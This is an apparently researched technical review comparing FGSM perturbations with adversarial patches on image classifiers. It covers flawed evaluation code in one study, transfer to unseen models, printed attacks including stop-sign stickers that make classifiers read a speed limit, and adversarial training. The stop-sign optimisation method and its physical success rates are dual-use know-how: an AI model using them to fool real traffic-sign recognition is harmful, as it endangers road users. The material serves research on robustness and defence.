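The results for DenseNet-161 don't show whether FGSM or the best patch caused more errors. The network misclassified 94% of images under FGSM, and it labelled 47% of images "computer keyboard" under the patch. The other 53% of patched images may have kept their correct label or received a different wrong label, but Sen and Dasgupta did not record which.

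A patch's error rate is at least as high as its target rate, and on the other two networks the target rates are high enough to compare with FGSM's error rates. Four of the five large patches on GoogLeNet had target rates between 95.6% and 98.8%, while FGSM's error rate never exceeded 95.5%. On ResNet-34, the large "cock" and "balloon" patches had target rates slightly above FGSM's error rate of 97.0%. Taken at face value, these patches caused at least as many errors as FGSM and also controlled the label.

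Sen and Dasgupta call the patch the more dangerous attack, partly because its maker doesn't need to know which image it will appear in. That reason is about convenience, which neither set of figures measures.

### Whose images and whose patches?

Sen and Dasgupta's results suggest that they tested the networks on far fewer images than the whole ImageNet dataset, which they say they used. Every error rate in their tables is a multiple of 0.02%, or one image in 5,000. The accuracies in PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* imply top-1 errors of 26.7%, 30.2% and 22.9% for the three networks, 5 to 8 points higher than the errors Sen and Dasgupta report.

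Sen and Dasgupta's results for ResNet-34 match those of the University of Amsterdam tutorial in the UvA DLC Notebooks, which uses 5,000 images, five for each label. Both give a top-1 error of 19.10% without an attack and 93.56% under FGSM at an ε of 0.02. The top-5 errors under attack, 60.54% and 60.52%, differ by one image. Sen and Dasgupta's image numbers also fit a set sorted by label with five images each, in which images 5 to 9 are goldfish, 10 to 14 great white sharks and 15 to 19 tiger sharks. Their image 6 is a goldfish, image 13 a great white shark and image 18 a tiger shark.

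The most likely explanation is that Sen and Dasgupta used the tutorial's images and code, although their reference list doesn't include the tutorial. If they did, that affects how to interpret the patch results.

Sen and Dasgupta describe their patches as five randomly chosen images, but the patches were probably trained. The tutorial trains each patch by starting from a plain grey square and optimising it over five passes through 4,500 images, with the other 500 held back as a check. Brown and colleagues' picture of a real toaster worked poorly as a patch, so an ordinary picture of a balloon covering 2% of the image would be very unlikely to succeed 81% of the time.

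#### Up to four patches at once

The tutorial's evaluation code has a flaw that raises the success rates. The code is meant to test each image four times, with one patch at a new random position each time, and average the results. But the function that places the patch writes it directly into the stored image, and the loop never restores the original. Patches therefore accumulate, and by the fourth test the image contains four, which can cover a third of its area when each patch is 64 pixels wide.

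The published averages still limit what the success rate for a single patch can be. If the average over the four placements is a, the first placement's success rate is at least 4a − 3, which it equals only if the last three always succeed. If extra patches never reduce success, the first rate is also at most a.

If Sen and Dasgupta used this code, their 64-pixel "cock" patch on ResNet-34 had a single-patch rate between 91.3% and 97.8%. For the 32-pixel "balloon" patch, the range is 25% to 81%, which is too wide to be very useful. The best GoogLeNet patches could have had a rate as low as 95.0%, just under FGSM's maximum of 95.5%, so the patch's apparent lead may not be real.

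The 0.01% rate for "cock" on DenseNet-161 supports the assumption, because it would be half an image out of 5,000. It is possible only with more attempts, such as the roughly 20,000 that four placements per image produce.

The tutorial's published patch results also include the 4,500 training images. This probably matters less, because the tutorial reports that patches usually did as well on held-out images.

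#### The same results for three networks

*Adversarial Attacks on Image Classification Models* (Sen, Sen and Chatterjee, 2023), a follow-up study, provides stronger evidence of the link. It tested ResNet-101, AlexNet and RegNetY 400MF in the same way. For a "toaster" patch at the three sizes, it reports target rates of 48.89%, 90.48% and 98.58% on both AlexNet and RegNetY. The ResNet-101 rates are the same except that the first is 48.69%. All three top-5 rates are identical across the networks.

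Results from three networks this different would not match to a hundredth of a percentage point. The numbers are the tutorial's results for ResNet-34. The tutorial's code stores results by target label, not by network, so anyone who switches networks and asks for "toaster" gets the old ResNet-34 figures. The study's finding that "toaster" was usually the most effective patch depends on these repeated rows, because no other patch scored higher at any size on AlexNet or RegNetY.

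The code saves the patches the same way, under only their label and size. If Sen and Dasgupta switched networks without deleting these files, they would have tested old patches on a new network. That could explain why the "cock" patch succeeded on 97.8% of images on ResNet-34 but 0.9% on GoogLeNet, where the other four large patches all passed 95%. It could also explain the low rates on DenseNet-161, but so could a failed training run, and the published figures aren't enough to distinguish the two.

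The follow-up's FGSM results don't have this problem, because the tutorial recomputes that attack for each network. ResNet-101's error peaked at 92.2% and fell to 91.1% at the largest ε, while AlexNet's was still rising when it reached 99.5%. So the levelling-off that Sen and Dasgupta found is common over this range of ε, but not universal.

### One scale for both attacks

Even with the same definition of success, a comparison needs some way to match a limit on pixel change with a limit on area. The linear model from the second section provides one. For an image with n pixel values on the 0-to-1 scale and gradient entries of average size m, FGSM changes the score by

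ε · n · m

A patch covers a share f of the image, and its maker can set each value inside to 0 or 1, whichever helps. A value x then moves by 1 − x if its gradient is positive, and by x if it is negative. If both signs are equally common, the average movement is

½(1 − x) + ½x = 0.5

whatever the original brightness. The patch therefore changes the score by 0.5 · f · n · m. The two attacks are equally strong when

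f = ε / 0.5

An ε of 8 grey levels is 0.0314 on this scale, so the matching patch covers 6.3% of the image. On a 224-by-224 image, that is a square of about 56 by 56 pixels. The same formula converts other patches:

| Patch on a 224-by-224 image | Share of image | FGSM of equal strength |
|---|---|---|
| 16 by 16 pixels | 0.5% | ε = 0.65 |
| 32 by 32 pixels | 2.0% | ε = 2.6 |
| 48 by 48 pixels | 4.6% | ε = 5.9 |
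| 56 by 56 pixels | 6.3% | ε = 8 |
| 64 by 64 pixels | 8.2% | ε = 10.4 |
| 79 by 79 pixels | 12.4% | ε = 15.9 |

On this scale, Sen and Dasgupta gave their largest patches nearly twice the budget of their strongest FGSM attack, which had an ε of 5.7. The 48-pixel patch is the fair match for that attack. On ResNet-34, the patch reached its target on 68% to 92% of images, while FGSM caused errors on 97%. But the patch had the harder task and may have had extra copies, so even this closer comparison doesn't show which attack does more damage.

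The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The score must respond linearly, even when a pixel goes from black to white.
- The gradient inside the patch must be as large, on average, as in the rest of the image. If it is twice as large, the patch needs only half the area.
- The attacker must design the patch for that one image. A universal patch can't match the gradient's signs on every photograph, so it needs more area.
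- Both attacks must have the same goal.

### Where real networks depart from the scale

*Patch-Fool* comes close to meeting the last two assumptions. It attacks individual images, aims for any wrong label and reports the remaining accuracy. It tests ResNet-50 and the transformer DeiT-small, using the weights their developers released. One attack is a 20-step PGD over the whole image, and the other changes a single 16-by-16-pixel square, the size of one DeiT-small tile. The ε values below are in grey levels.

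| Attack | ResNet-50 accuracy | DeiT-small accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 79.5% |
| Whole image, ε = 0.26 | 35.0% | 53.7% |
| Whole image, ε = 0.77 | 1.4% | 11.4% |
| One tile, ε = 8 | 51.2% | 66.8% |
| One tile, ε = 32 | 35.2% | 45.8% |
| One tile, ε = 128 | 24.6% | 14.5% |
| One tile, no limit | 24.0% | 6.3% |

According to the linear model, a tile with no limit is about as strong as a whole-image attack with an ε of 0.65, so the third and last rows should be similar. Instead, the whole-image attack did more damage to ResNet-50, which kept 1.4% accuracy under that attack and 24.0% under the tile. The tile did more damage to the transformer, DeiT-small, which kept 6.3% accuracy under the tile and 11.4% under the whole-image attack. The whole-image attack's slightly larger budget can't explain the DeiT-small result and is unlikely to account for the gap of more than 22 points on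 ResNet-50.

The rows for one tile show where linearity fails. Raising ε above 128 barely strengthens the attack on ResNet-50, while DeiT-small's accuracy keeps falling. Lovisotto and colleagues' account of how a patch captures attention may explain the difference.

The gradient is larger in some parts of an image than in others. An ε of 8 in one tile averages only 0.04 grey levels over the whole image, yet it lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 25 points. *Patch-Fool* chooses the tile where the network is most sensitive, using the gradient for ResNets and the attention scores for transformers. With no limit on pixel change, ResNet-50's accuracy was 24.0% when tiles were chosen this way and 31.6% when they were chosen at random. DeiT-small's was 6.3% and 7.4%, so the choice of tile mattered less for the transformer.

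Another experiment in *Patch-Fool* isolates the effect of spreading the changes out. The attacker could alter 0.5% of the pixels, about as many as one tile contains, by any amount. When all of these pixels were in one tile, accuracy was 24.0% for ResNet-50 and 7.9% for DeiT-small. When the attacker could choose pixels anywhere in the image, accuracy fell to 0.2% for ResNet-50 and 3.6% for DeiT-small. Some gain is expected because the attacker can find more sensitive pixels, but the gain was much larger against ResNet-50, the convolutional network.

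### Are transformers harder to fool?

In the *Patch-Fool* results, which network looks safer also depends on the attack. DeiT-small does better than ResNet-50 against every whole-image attack in the table and against weak changes to one tile, but ResNet-50 does better when the attacker can change the tile strongly. The order reverses somewhere between an ε of 32 and 128.

#### Whole-image attacks

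Researchers disagree about whether transformers have a real advantage over convolutional networks against whole-image attacks. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) attributes many early claims of this advantage to unfair comparisons between large, extensively pre-trained transformers and smaller convolutional networks. It describes a study by Bai and colleagues that matched the conditions and found that convolutional networks could equal or beat transformers under PGD.

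The strength of the attack matters too. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2022) ran FGSM, PGD and a third gradient attack on publicly available networks, with ε between 0.1 and 8 for the first two. ResNets were generally easier to fool. Under FGSM, however, DeiT-small had an advantage only when ε was below about 2.5, and it was as easy to fool as the ResNets when ε was between about 4.5 and 8. These thresholds are converted from the paper's decibel measurements of image quality, assuming a change of equal size at every pixel. Under PGD, all the networks failed almost completely at the larger distortions.

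Testing with FGSM alone can make transformers, like convolutional networks, look safer than they are. In *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026), DeiT models and related transformers scored 24% to 33% under FGSM on a 100-label version of ImageNet, but 0.6% to 9.4% under PGD.

Kim and colleagues suspect that the usual attacks are biased against convolutional networks. Gradient attacks on pixels tend to add fine-grained noise, and convolutional networks rely more on fine detail, while transformers rely more on broad shapes. The researchers therefore also attacked the image's Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves. The phase attack, which shifts the waves' positions, was the most effective method against the standard transformers, while changing pixels directly worked best against ResNets. When the attacks were strong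 enough to succeed often, the phase attack fooled transformers more easily than ResNets. So a transformer's resistance to FGSM doesn't extend to every faint change across the whole image.

#### Patches aligned with the grid

Against small patches made for individual images, transformers do worse even with matched training. On images that both of their matched networks classified correctly, Gu and colleagues gave the attacker full control of the pixels in one to four tiles:

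| Tiles attacked | ResNet-50 fooled | DeiT-small fooled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 2 | 59.3% | 95.4% |
| 3 | 77.1% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 87.2% | 100% |

DeiT-small was also more vulnerable than ResNet-50 when the attacker wanted a particular label, with one tile succeeding on 24.9% of images compared with 7.4%.

Each of these patches covers exactly one of the transformer's tiles, so the attacker controls a whole token. When Gu and colleagues instead made a patch of the same size for a random position, it usually covered parts of several tiles, and DeiT-small's fooling rate fell from 61.5% to 47.9%. Alignment with the tiles therefore explains a good part, but not all, of the transformer's extra weakness.

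Alignment matters even more if the attacker moves a finished patch. After a shift of one pixel, a patch made for DeiT-small fooled it on about 0.3% of images. After a shift of 16 pixels, which placed the patch exactly over the next tile, it fooled the model on about 8%. On the smaller DeiT-tiny, the rates were about 2.5% and 29%. On ResNet-50, which has no such grid, the rate stayed below 0.4% after either shift.

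Shao made targeted universal patches for the transformer ViT-B/16, which succeeded on 6.7% of images at 48 by 48 pixels, 69.6% at 64 and 97.1% at 80. The tutorial's 48-pixel patches reached 86% to 94% on ResNet-34, or at least 44% after the correction for leftover patches, so the transformer was harder to fool by this measure. This is only weak evidence because the two projects used different methods and target labels, but there is no sign here that a transformer's weakness to aligned tiles extends to a sticker at an arbitrary position.

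#### The effect of training

Architecture is only part of the explanation, because two studies of faint changes to a single tile found opposite results for the same pair of networks. With ε limited to about 8, Gu and colleagues fooled DeiT-tiny on 11.2% of images and ResNet-18 on 2.9%. In *Patch-Fool*, ResNet-18 was more vulnerable, with 45.3% accuracy under attack compared with 57.6% for DeiT-tiny. Gu and colleagues had trained both networks the same way, while *Patch-Fool* used the released versions and picked the most vulnerable tile.

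Gu and colleagues also showed that a training detail can change how vulnerable a single architecture is to patches. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with weight standardisation, which rescales the network's weights, and a patch fooled it on 51.3% of images. When they added group normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, the rate rose to 71.1%. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 94%.

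Pre-training can have an even larger effect. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned four versions of ViT-B/16 that had different pre-training to recognise whether an image contained a person. They made a patch for each version, covering 30% to 60% of the image. The patches caused one version to miss 40.0% of the people and another to miss 99.97%. Patches that large can hide the person regardless of their pattern, so these rates aren't comparable with those for small patches. But the two rates differ by 60 percentage points even though the networks had the same architecture and the patches were in the same range of sizes.

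## Do the attacks work on unseen models and through a camera?

Both attacks can fool models the attacker has never had access to, and both can work after being printed and photographed, but they usually succeed less often than in white-box digital tests. FGSM noise computed on one ImageNet network makes other convolutional networks misclassify about a third to a half of images, and transformers far fewer. Patches also lose much of their effect on unseen models, especially when the attacker wants a particular label. A patch is more practical in front of a camera because the attacker can stick it on an object, whereas FGSM noise has to cover the whole picture.

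### Why an attack on one model can fool another

An attacker without access to the target model has to craft the attack on a surrogate model and rely on it transferring to the target. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) attributes successful transfer to weaknesses the models share or to similar boundaries between their labels.

The linear model from the second section shows that an attack can transfer even when the surrogate and the target have little in common. Suppose all entries of the target's gradient have the same magnitude, and a share q of them have the same sign as the surrogate's. Changes to the pixel values where the signs agree raise the target's loss and the other changes lower it, so the attack keeps a fraction 2q − 1 of the effect it would have with the target's own gradient. If the signs agree on 55% of the values,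 that fraction is 10%. Random noise of the same size typically has only 1/388 of the full effect on a 224-by-224 image, so the transferred attack is about 39 times as strong as the noise.

The same calculation suggests that a larger ε should help an attack transfer, since it can make up for poor agreement. Kurakin and colleagues found such an effect between two Inception v3 networks. When they raised ε from 8 to 16, the number of images that fooled the source network grew by less than 1%, but the number that also fooled the other network grew by more than 20%.

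### One step against many

Kurakin and colleagues tested transfer among four networks: two copies of Inception v3 with different random starting weights, an Inception v3 with a different activation function, and Inception v4. For each network, they altered 1,000 images to attack it, using an ε of 16, and tested the altered images on the other three.

| Attack | Error rate on the source network | Error rate on the other networks | Transfer rate |
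|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 62–70% | 45–55% | 47–59% |
| Many steps away from the correct label | 73–79% | 40–51% | 30–46% |
| Many steps towards the least likely label | 99–100% | 27–35% | 9–15% |

The transfer rate covers only images that the source network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The attack that was strongest on the source network transferred worst. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks overfit to the source network's weights, but they didn't test this.

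FGSM's transfer rate is well above that of the untargeted iterative attack, but the error rate it causes on all images is only 1 to 10 percentage points higher. The images on which FGSM fools the source network may be the easier ones, which would raise its transfer rate. Inception v3 gets about 22% of images wrong without any attack, so the least-likely-label attack added little on the other networks.

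FGSM's transfer rate between the two copies of Inception v3 was only 56% in one direction and 58% in the other, even though both had the same architecture and training images.

### FGSM on newer networks

Wang and colleagues measured transfer from ResNet-50 to seven other networks, again at an ε of 16. The table gives the error rate for ResNet-50 and four of the others:

| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | Swin | ViT |
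|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 19.4% | 11.9% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 15.7% | 7.5% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 28.1% | 14.5% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 88.3% | 68.4% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 96.3% | 90.6% |

FGSM fooled every unseen network in the table more often than the plain ten-step attack did, consistent with Kurakin and colleagues' experiment. It even fooled VGG-16 more often than ResNet-50, the network whose gradient it used. It caused few errors on the two transformers, Swin and ViT.

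Adding momentum is enough to beat FGSM on all four unseen networks, and newer methods do far better, so Kurakin and colleagues' conclusion that one-step attacks were the best choice for black-box attackers is out of date. MEF looks for changes that still work if the image shifts slightly in any direction. OPS applies random transformations and perturbations while it optimises, an idea close to expectation over transformation. OPS fooled ViT on 90.6% of images, compared with 11.9% for FGSM, so FGSM's low rate is due more to the weakness of the attack than to any safety in keeping a model's weights secret.

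On medical images, the choice of single-model attack hardly affected success on unseen models. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports a white-box success rate of 91.5% for FGSM and at least 97.7% for several iterative attacks. On unseen models, every attack computed on a single model succeeded between 80.5% and 81.4% of the time, while an ensemble attack reached 92.3%. Transfer rates between transformers were 91% to 93% for every pair. They varied more among convolutional networks, where ResNet-50 was the hardest target at 72% to 74%. These rates are much higher than those on ImageNet, so a transfer rate measured on one kind of image does not reliably predict the rate on another.

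### Patches on unseen models

Brown and colleagues repeated their 400-photograph test of the toaster patch in a black-box setting, training the patch on four networks and testing it on a fifth. They plotted the result as a curve but didn't give a success rate in the text. All five networks were convolutional, so the test doesn't cover transformers.

Later results are weaker for attacks that aim for a particular label. For example, Pintor and colleagues' ready-made patches produced their target label for at most 11% of images on the unseen models GoogLeNet, MobileNet and Inception v3, although the patches covered only 5% of the image.

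Dutta and Zhang tested untargeted transfer to six convolutional networks without adapting their patches for transfer. Success depended on how similar the two networks' architectures were and on their relative sizes. For a stronger black-box attack, they ran 400 optimisation steps on a surrogate and then 200 steps guided by the target's outputs, using up to 12,000 queries per image. This worked well on several networks, but an attacker can't use it on a system that limits queries or never reveals its output.

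A patch that works on many images may still fail on other models. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) studied segmentation networks, which label every pixel of a street scene. Its patches worked on unseen street scenes and on images of a different size, but a patch trained for one network was of practical use only against that network. Classifiers may be easier targets, because a patch has to change the labels of many pixels to do much damage to segmentation.

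### What a camera does to an attack

A printer and a camera change an image's pixel values in several ways:

- The printer can't reproduce every colour accurately.
- Lighting changes the brightness and colour of the whole picture.
- The camera's pixels don't line up with the printed ones, so each of them mixes several neighbouring values.
- From further away, the object covers fewer pixels, and more of its detail blends together.
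- An angled view squeezes the pattern in one direction.

Blending is particularly damaging to FGSM noise because the noise can raise one pixel and lower the next. If a camera pixel averages four printed values whose changes have random signs, the typical change is half of ε. A change of one grey level shrinks to half a level, which rounding or camera noise can easily hide. A solid black area several pixels wide stays black after the same averaging, except at its edges. A bold pattern can still fail if its effect depends on fine detail or an exact position, so patch makers train with random positions, sizes and rotations.

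Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) also point out, in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, that digital attacks usually change the background as well as the object. Someone attacking a road sign can't control the scenery behind it, which changes as the camera moves.

### Photographs of printed FGSM images

Kurakin and colleagues tested whether FGSM attacks still work through a camera. They printed original and attacked images on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a Nexus 5x phone, and used QR codes in the corners to straighten and crop the photographs automatically. They held the phone by hand in ordinary indoor light, pointing it roughly straight at the page. They then classified the cropped photographs with Inception v3, the same network they had used to compute the attacks.

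For each attack and ε, they used 102 randomly chosen images and discarded up to 10% of the photographs because the software couldn't find the QR codes. The table converts their accuracies to error rates:

| Attack | ε | Attacked images, digital | Attacked images, photographed | Original images, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 64.7% | 45.5% | 34.3% |
| FGSM | 4 | 66.7% | 47.1% | 27.5% |
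| FGSM | 8 | 69.6% | 51.0% | 29.4% |
| FGSM | 16 | 63.7% | 63.6% | 20.2% |
| Many steps towards the least likely label | 2 | 79.4% | 31.4% | 28.4% |
| Many steps towards the least likely label | 4 | 90.2% | 24.2% | 23.2% |
| Many steps towards the least likely label | 8 | 100.0% | 30.4% | 23.5% |
| Many steps towards the least likely label | 16 | 99.0% | 40.0% | 28.9% |

The last column matters because the network also misclassified many photographs of unaltered images. At an ε of 16, FGSM raised the error rate on photographs by 43 percentage points. At an ε of 2, the increase was only 11 points, little more than sampling error for so few images. Kurakin and colleagues didn't test an ε of 1, the size of the change in the panda picture.

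The iterative attack worked almost perfectly on digital images but had little effect once they were printed and photographed. At an ε of 4, the error rate was 24.2% for photographs of attacked images and 23.2% for photographs of the originals. Kurakin and colleagues think iterative attacks rely on subtler patterns, which printing and photography destroy more easily.

They also calculated a destruction rate, the share of successful attacks that stop working once the image is photographed. For FGSM, it fell from 61.1% at an ε of 2 to 12.5% at an ε of 16. For the least-likely-label attack, it was between 72% and 90%.

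An attacker using FGSM can improve the odds by printing only the most promising images. In a second test, Kurakin and colleagues chose images on which the digital attack had succeeded with at least 80% confidence and the correct label had dropped out of the top five. With FGSM at an ε of 16, the network misclassified 94.9% of the photographs. The same selection made the untargeted iterative attack less effective, with 40.0% of photographs misclassified at the same ε, compared with 51.0% for random images. High confidence before printing therefore doesn't guarantee that an attack will work on a photograph of the print.

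"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" tested each distortion separately on 1,000 digital images to see which ones made the attacks fail. Changes in brightness and contrast made less than 5% of successful FGSM attacks fail. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression had a larger effect, causing up to 80% to 90% of iterative attacks to fail. FGSM was again the most resistant method.

Kurakin and colleagues also showed several of their prints to a phone app that ran a different classifier, and the app's labels changed from correct to incorrect. This was a demonstration, and they did not report a success rate.

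#### Optimising for the printer

Kurakin and colleagues did not adapt their attacks to the camera. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with an adaptation called STE, which computes the loss from the classifier's predictions on physical images instead of digital ones. The test used six printed images, 113 handheld photographs taken with an iPhone 13 Pro, and an ε of 2, 4, 8 or 16. STE strengthened both FGSM and PGD, and in many cases the classifier got none of the photographs right. The adapted attacks worked poorly on the original digital files. The study identifies distortion from printing as the main obstacle, so a faint perturbation can still work through a camera if the attacker accounts for that distortion.

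Six images are too few to establish a general success rate, and the set-up favoured the attacker. In both experiments, the attacker supplied the entire picture, and software cropped the photograph to the picture's exact borders. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that Kurakin and colleagues' prints seem to work only in limited settings, with the page directly in front of the camera and small variations in light, distance and angle. FGSM noise made for a photograph of a dog is of little use to someone who wants a camera to mislabel a real dog.

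### The printed toaster

An attacker can use Brown and colleagues' patch without editing the picture itself. They printed it on a standard colour printer and laid it on a table beside a banana and a notebook. Adding the patch changed VGG16's label for the scene from "banana" (97% confidence) to "toaster" (99% confidence). VGG16 was one of the five networks used to train the patch, so this was a white-box attack. Brown and colleagues provide only this example and a video as evidence, and give no success rate for printed patches.

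Brown and colleagues also tried the sticker on Demitasse, a third-party image recognition app for phones. It had some effect, but only when it filled a significant part of the image, more than it had needed to in the test with the banana on the table. The app involved both an unseen model and a camera, so we can't tell from this test how much each weakened the attack. They suspect that the printing was partly to blame, because they hadn't restricted the patch to colours that a printer reproduces well.

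### Stickers on stop signs

Eykholt and colleagues addressed the printing problem directly. They wanted black and white stickers, resembling graffiti, that would make a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), looks for the change δ that minimises

λ‖M · δ‖ + NPS + E[J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ)), y*)]

- M is a mask that confines the change to chosen parts of the sign.
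- The first term keeps the change small, with weight λ.
- NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce.
- The last term is the average loss for the target label y* over many views xᵢ of the sign, with Tᵢ adjusting the change to fit each view.

The views include real photographs of signs from different distances and angles as well as synthetic changes, because simulations can miss some physical effects.

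Eykholt and colleagues attacked two small classifiers that they had built themselves. LISA-CNN recognises 17 American signs and GTSRB-CNN recognises German ones, although they had replaced its German stop signs with American ones. In the stationary test, they photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. For the drive-by test, they mounted a phone on a car, approached the sign from about 250 feet at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame. The figures below are target rates:

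| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Stationary positions | Frames from the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster with faint changes across the sign | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Graffiti-style stickers | LISA-CNN | 10 of 15 | Not reported |
| Abstract black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
| Abstract black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |

The poster's success shows that changes can work outdoors without being confined to a small patch. But Eykholt and colleagues optimised these changes for many views, unlike FGSM noise. The attacker also has to cover the whole sign with a new print, whereas the stickers leave the original sign visible.

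These are white-box results for only two classifiers. Frames from one drive are also too similar to count as independent tests. Eykholt and colleagues cropped each sign by hand to match the images they had used to compute the attack. When they used partly random crops instead, the target rate for the abstract stickers fell to 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The classifiers still gave a wrong label in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively, and any wrong label for a stop sign could be dangerous.

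The method also worked on Inception v3, a much larger network. One sticker made the network classify a microwave as a "phone" in 9 of 10 positions, and another made it classify a coffee mug as a "cash machine" in 10 of 14. The failures were at the longer distances.

### Drive-through tests on more classifiers

Researchers went on using LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN as standard targets for years. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, asked whether the results depended on those two networks. They trained both architectures, and a third called CNN-STN, on each of the two sign collections. They then made an inconspicuous and a more visible attack for every combination, printed the altered stop signs, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. The table gives the share of attempts that produced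 the target label:

| Training images | Architecture | Inconspicuous attack | Visible attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| American signs (LISA) | LISA-CNN | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| American signs (LISA) | GTSRB-CNN | 52.0% | 61.0% |
| American signs (LISA) | CNN-STN | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| German signs (GTSRB) | LISA-CNN | 1.7% | 39.1% |
| German signs (GTSRB) | GTSRB-CNN | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| German signs (GTSRB) | CNN-STN | 0.0% | 100.0% |

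LISA-CNN failed completely against the inconspicuous attack when trained on one set of images but resisted it almost completely when trained on another. Pavlitska and colleagues think classifiers trained on the American collection were easier to fool because it was smaller. Even with a target rate of zero, a classifier may still have given images other wrong labels.

GTSRB-CNN's 2.7% and 4.6% are far below the 87.5% that Eykholt and colleagues reported for the same architecture, but the attacks differed. Pavlitska and colleagues used only synthetic variations during optimisation, without photographs of real signs, which may have made their prints less robust.

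An attack that works in a digital test can fail through a camera. When trained on American images, CNN-STN labelled both altered stop signs as speed limits on the computer, with 89% and 99.99% confidence, but neither printed sign fooled it through the camera. Pavlitska and colleagues suggest this may be because the changes were almost invisible. They also tested five general-purpose networks, including ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, but only digitally. These were generally harder to fool than the standard sign classifiers.

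### Patches around the edge of a sign

In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested photographs of printed attacks on unseen models. Their patch is a narrow ring along the edge of a traffic sign, with colours and textures that blend into the sign. It covers less than 10% of the image on average. They counted any wrong label as a success.

They made the patches on a GTSRB-CNN classifier and chose those that transferred best in digital tests. They printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them in daylight with a Xiaomi 14 phone, from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, straight on and at 15 degrees to either side. All four classifiers recognised the unaltered prints correctly. The attack succeeded in 78.3% of photographs against GTSRB-CNN, 51.7% against ResNet-50, 46.7% against ResNet-18 and 43.3% against MobileNetV3.

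Ji and colleagues took 18 photographs of each kind of sign but don't give the total. All four rates are consistent with a total of 180 photographs, or ten kinds of sign. The researchers had selected patches that transferred well, so the rates on the three unseen networks are probably higher than for a typical patch. In the other direction, patches from the two ResNets and MobileNet rarely fooled GTSRB-CNN, even without a camera.

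The viewing angle made little difference within this narrow range, but the success rate fell with distance. Even the longest distance was shorter than it would be on a road. A sign as wide as an A4 page (21 centimetres) looks as large from 1.5 metres as a 76-centimetre stop sign does from about 5.4 metres, and a car needs to recognise a stop sign from much further away.

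## Does protecting a classifier against one attack protect it against the other?

Classifiers that withstand small changes to every pixel usually still fail against patches, and training on patches gives little protection against those small changes. Training on FGSM images may not even protect a classifier against an iterative attack with the same ε.

### Training on FGSM images

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a defence in the same 2014 paper that introduced FGSM. In adversarial training, the network learns from attacked images as well as ordinary ones. The training program recomputes the attack at every step, because the gradient changes whenever the weights do. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised a mixture of two losses:

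α · J(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

The first term is the ordinary loss on the original image, and the second is the loss on its FGSM version. The weight α balances the two, and "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used 0.5. On MNIST, at an ε of 64 grey levels, training with this combined loss cut the maxout network's error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%.

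Kurakin and colleagues brought the method to ImageNet. In every batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with attacked versions and gave each of these 0.3 times the weight of an ordinary image, so the attacked images made up 23% of the total weight. They drew a new ε between 0 and 16 for each image, because networks trained with a single ε resisted only that ε. Their attack took one step towards the least likely label. The table shows Inception v3's accuracy at an ε of 8:

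| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely label | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Many steps towards the least likely label | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Many steps away from the correct label | 26.4% | 23.5% |

The defence removed nearly all of the one-step attack's effect but gave almost no protection against the iterative attacks. It lowered accuracy on unaltered images by less than one percentage point.

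One-step training measures the loss at only one attacked point per image, so a network can satisfy the training objective in two ways. It can keep the loss low everywhere within ε, as intended, or it can curve the loss surface so that the gradient at the original image points toward a harmless change. In the second case, an iterative attack can still find a point where the network fails, because it recomputes the gradient at each step.

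Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative attacks but found no benefit at that scale. They suggested that much larger networks might be needed.

### Label leaking

A network that Kurakin and colleagues trained on FGSM images classified FGSM-attacked test images more accurately than the originals, even though an attack shouldn't make images easier to recognise.

They traced the effect to the true label, which FGSM uses to compute its gradient. A single sign step is so simple and predictable that the network can learn to recognise it and infer the label from it. They say that a label has leaked if the network classifies an attacked image correctly when the attack used the true label, but wrongly when it didn't. The effect disappeared when the attack didn't use the true label. It also disappeared when the attack took many steps, probably because the resulting noise is more varied.

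The MNIST network from 2014 also leaked labels, for 79 of the 10,000 test digits at an ε of about 77 grey levels. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused far more errors than the leaks prevented.

Kurakin and colleagues therefore advise against testing a defence with the usual form of FGSM, which uses the true label. They suggest using the network's own top prediction instead. This removes the leak, but a network can still be vulnerable to iterative attacks. The network in the table failed against them even though it had never trained on attacks that used the true label.

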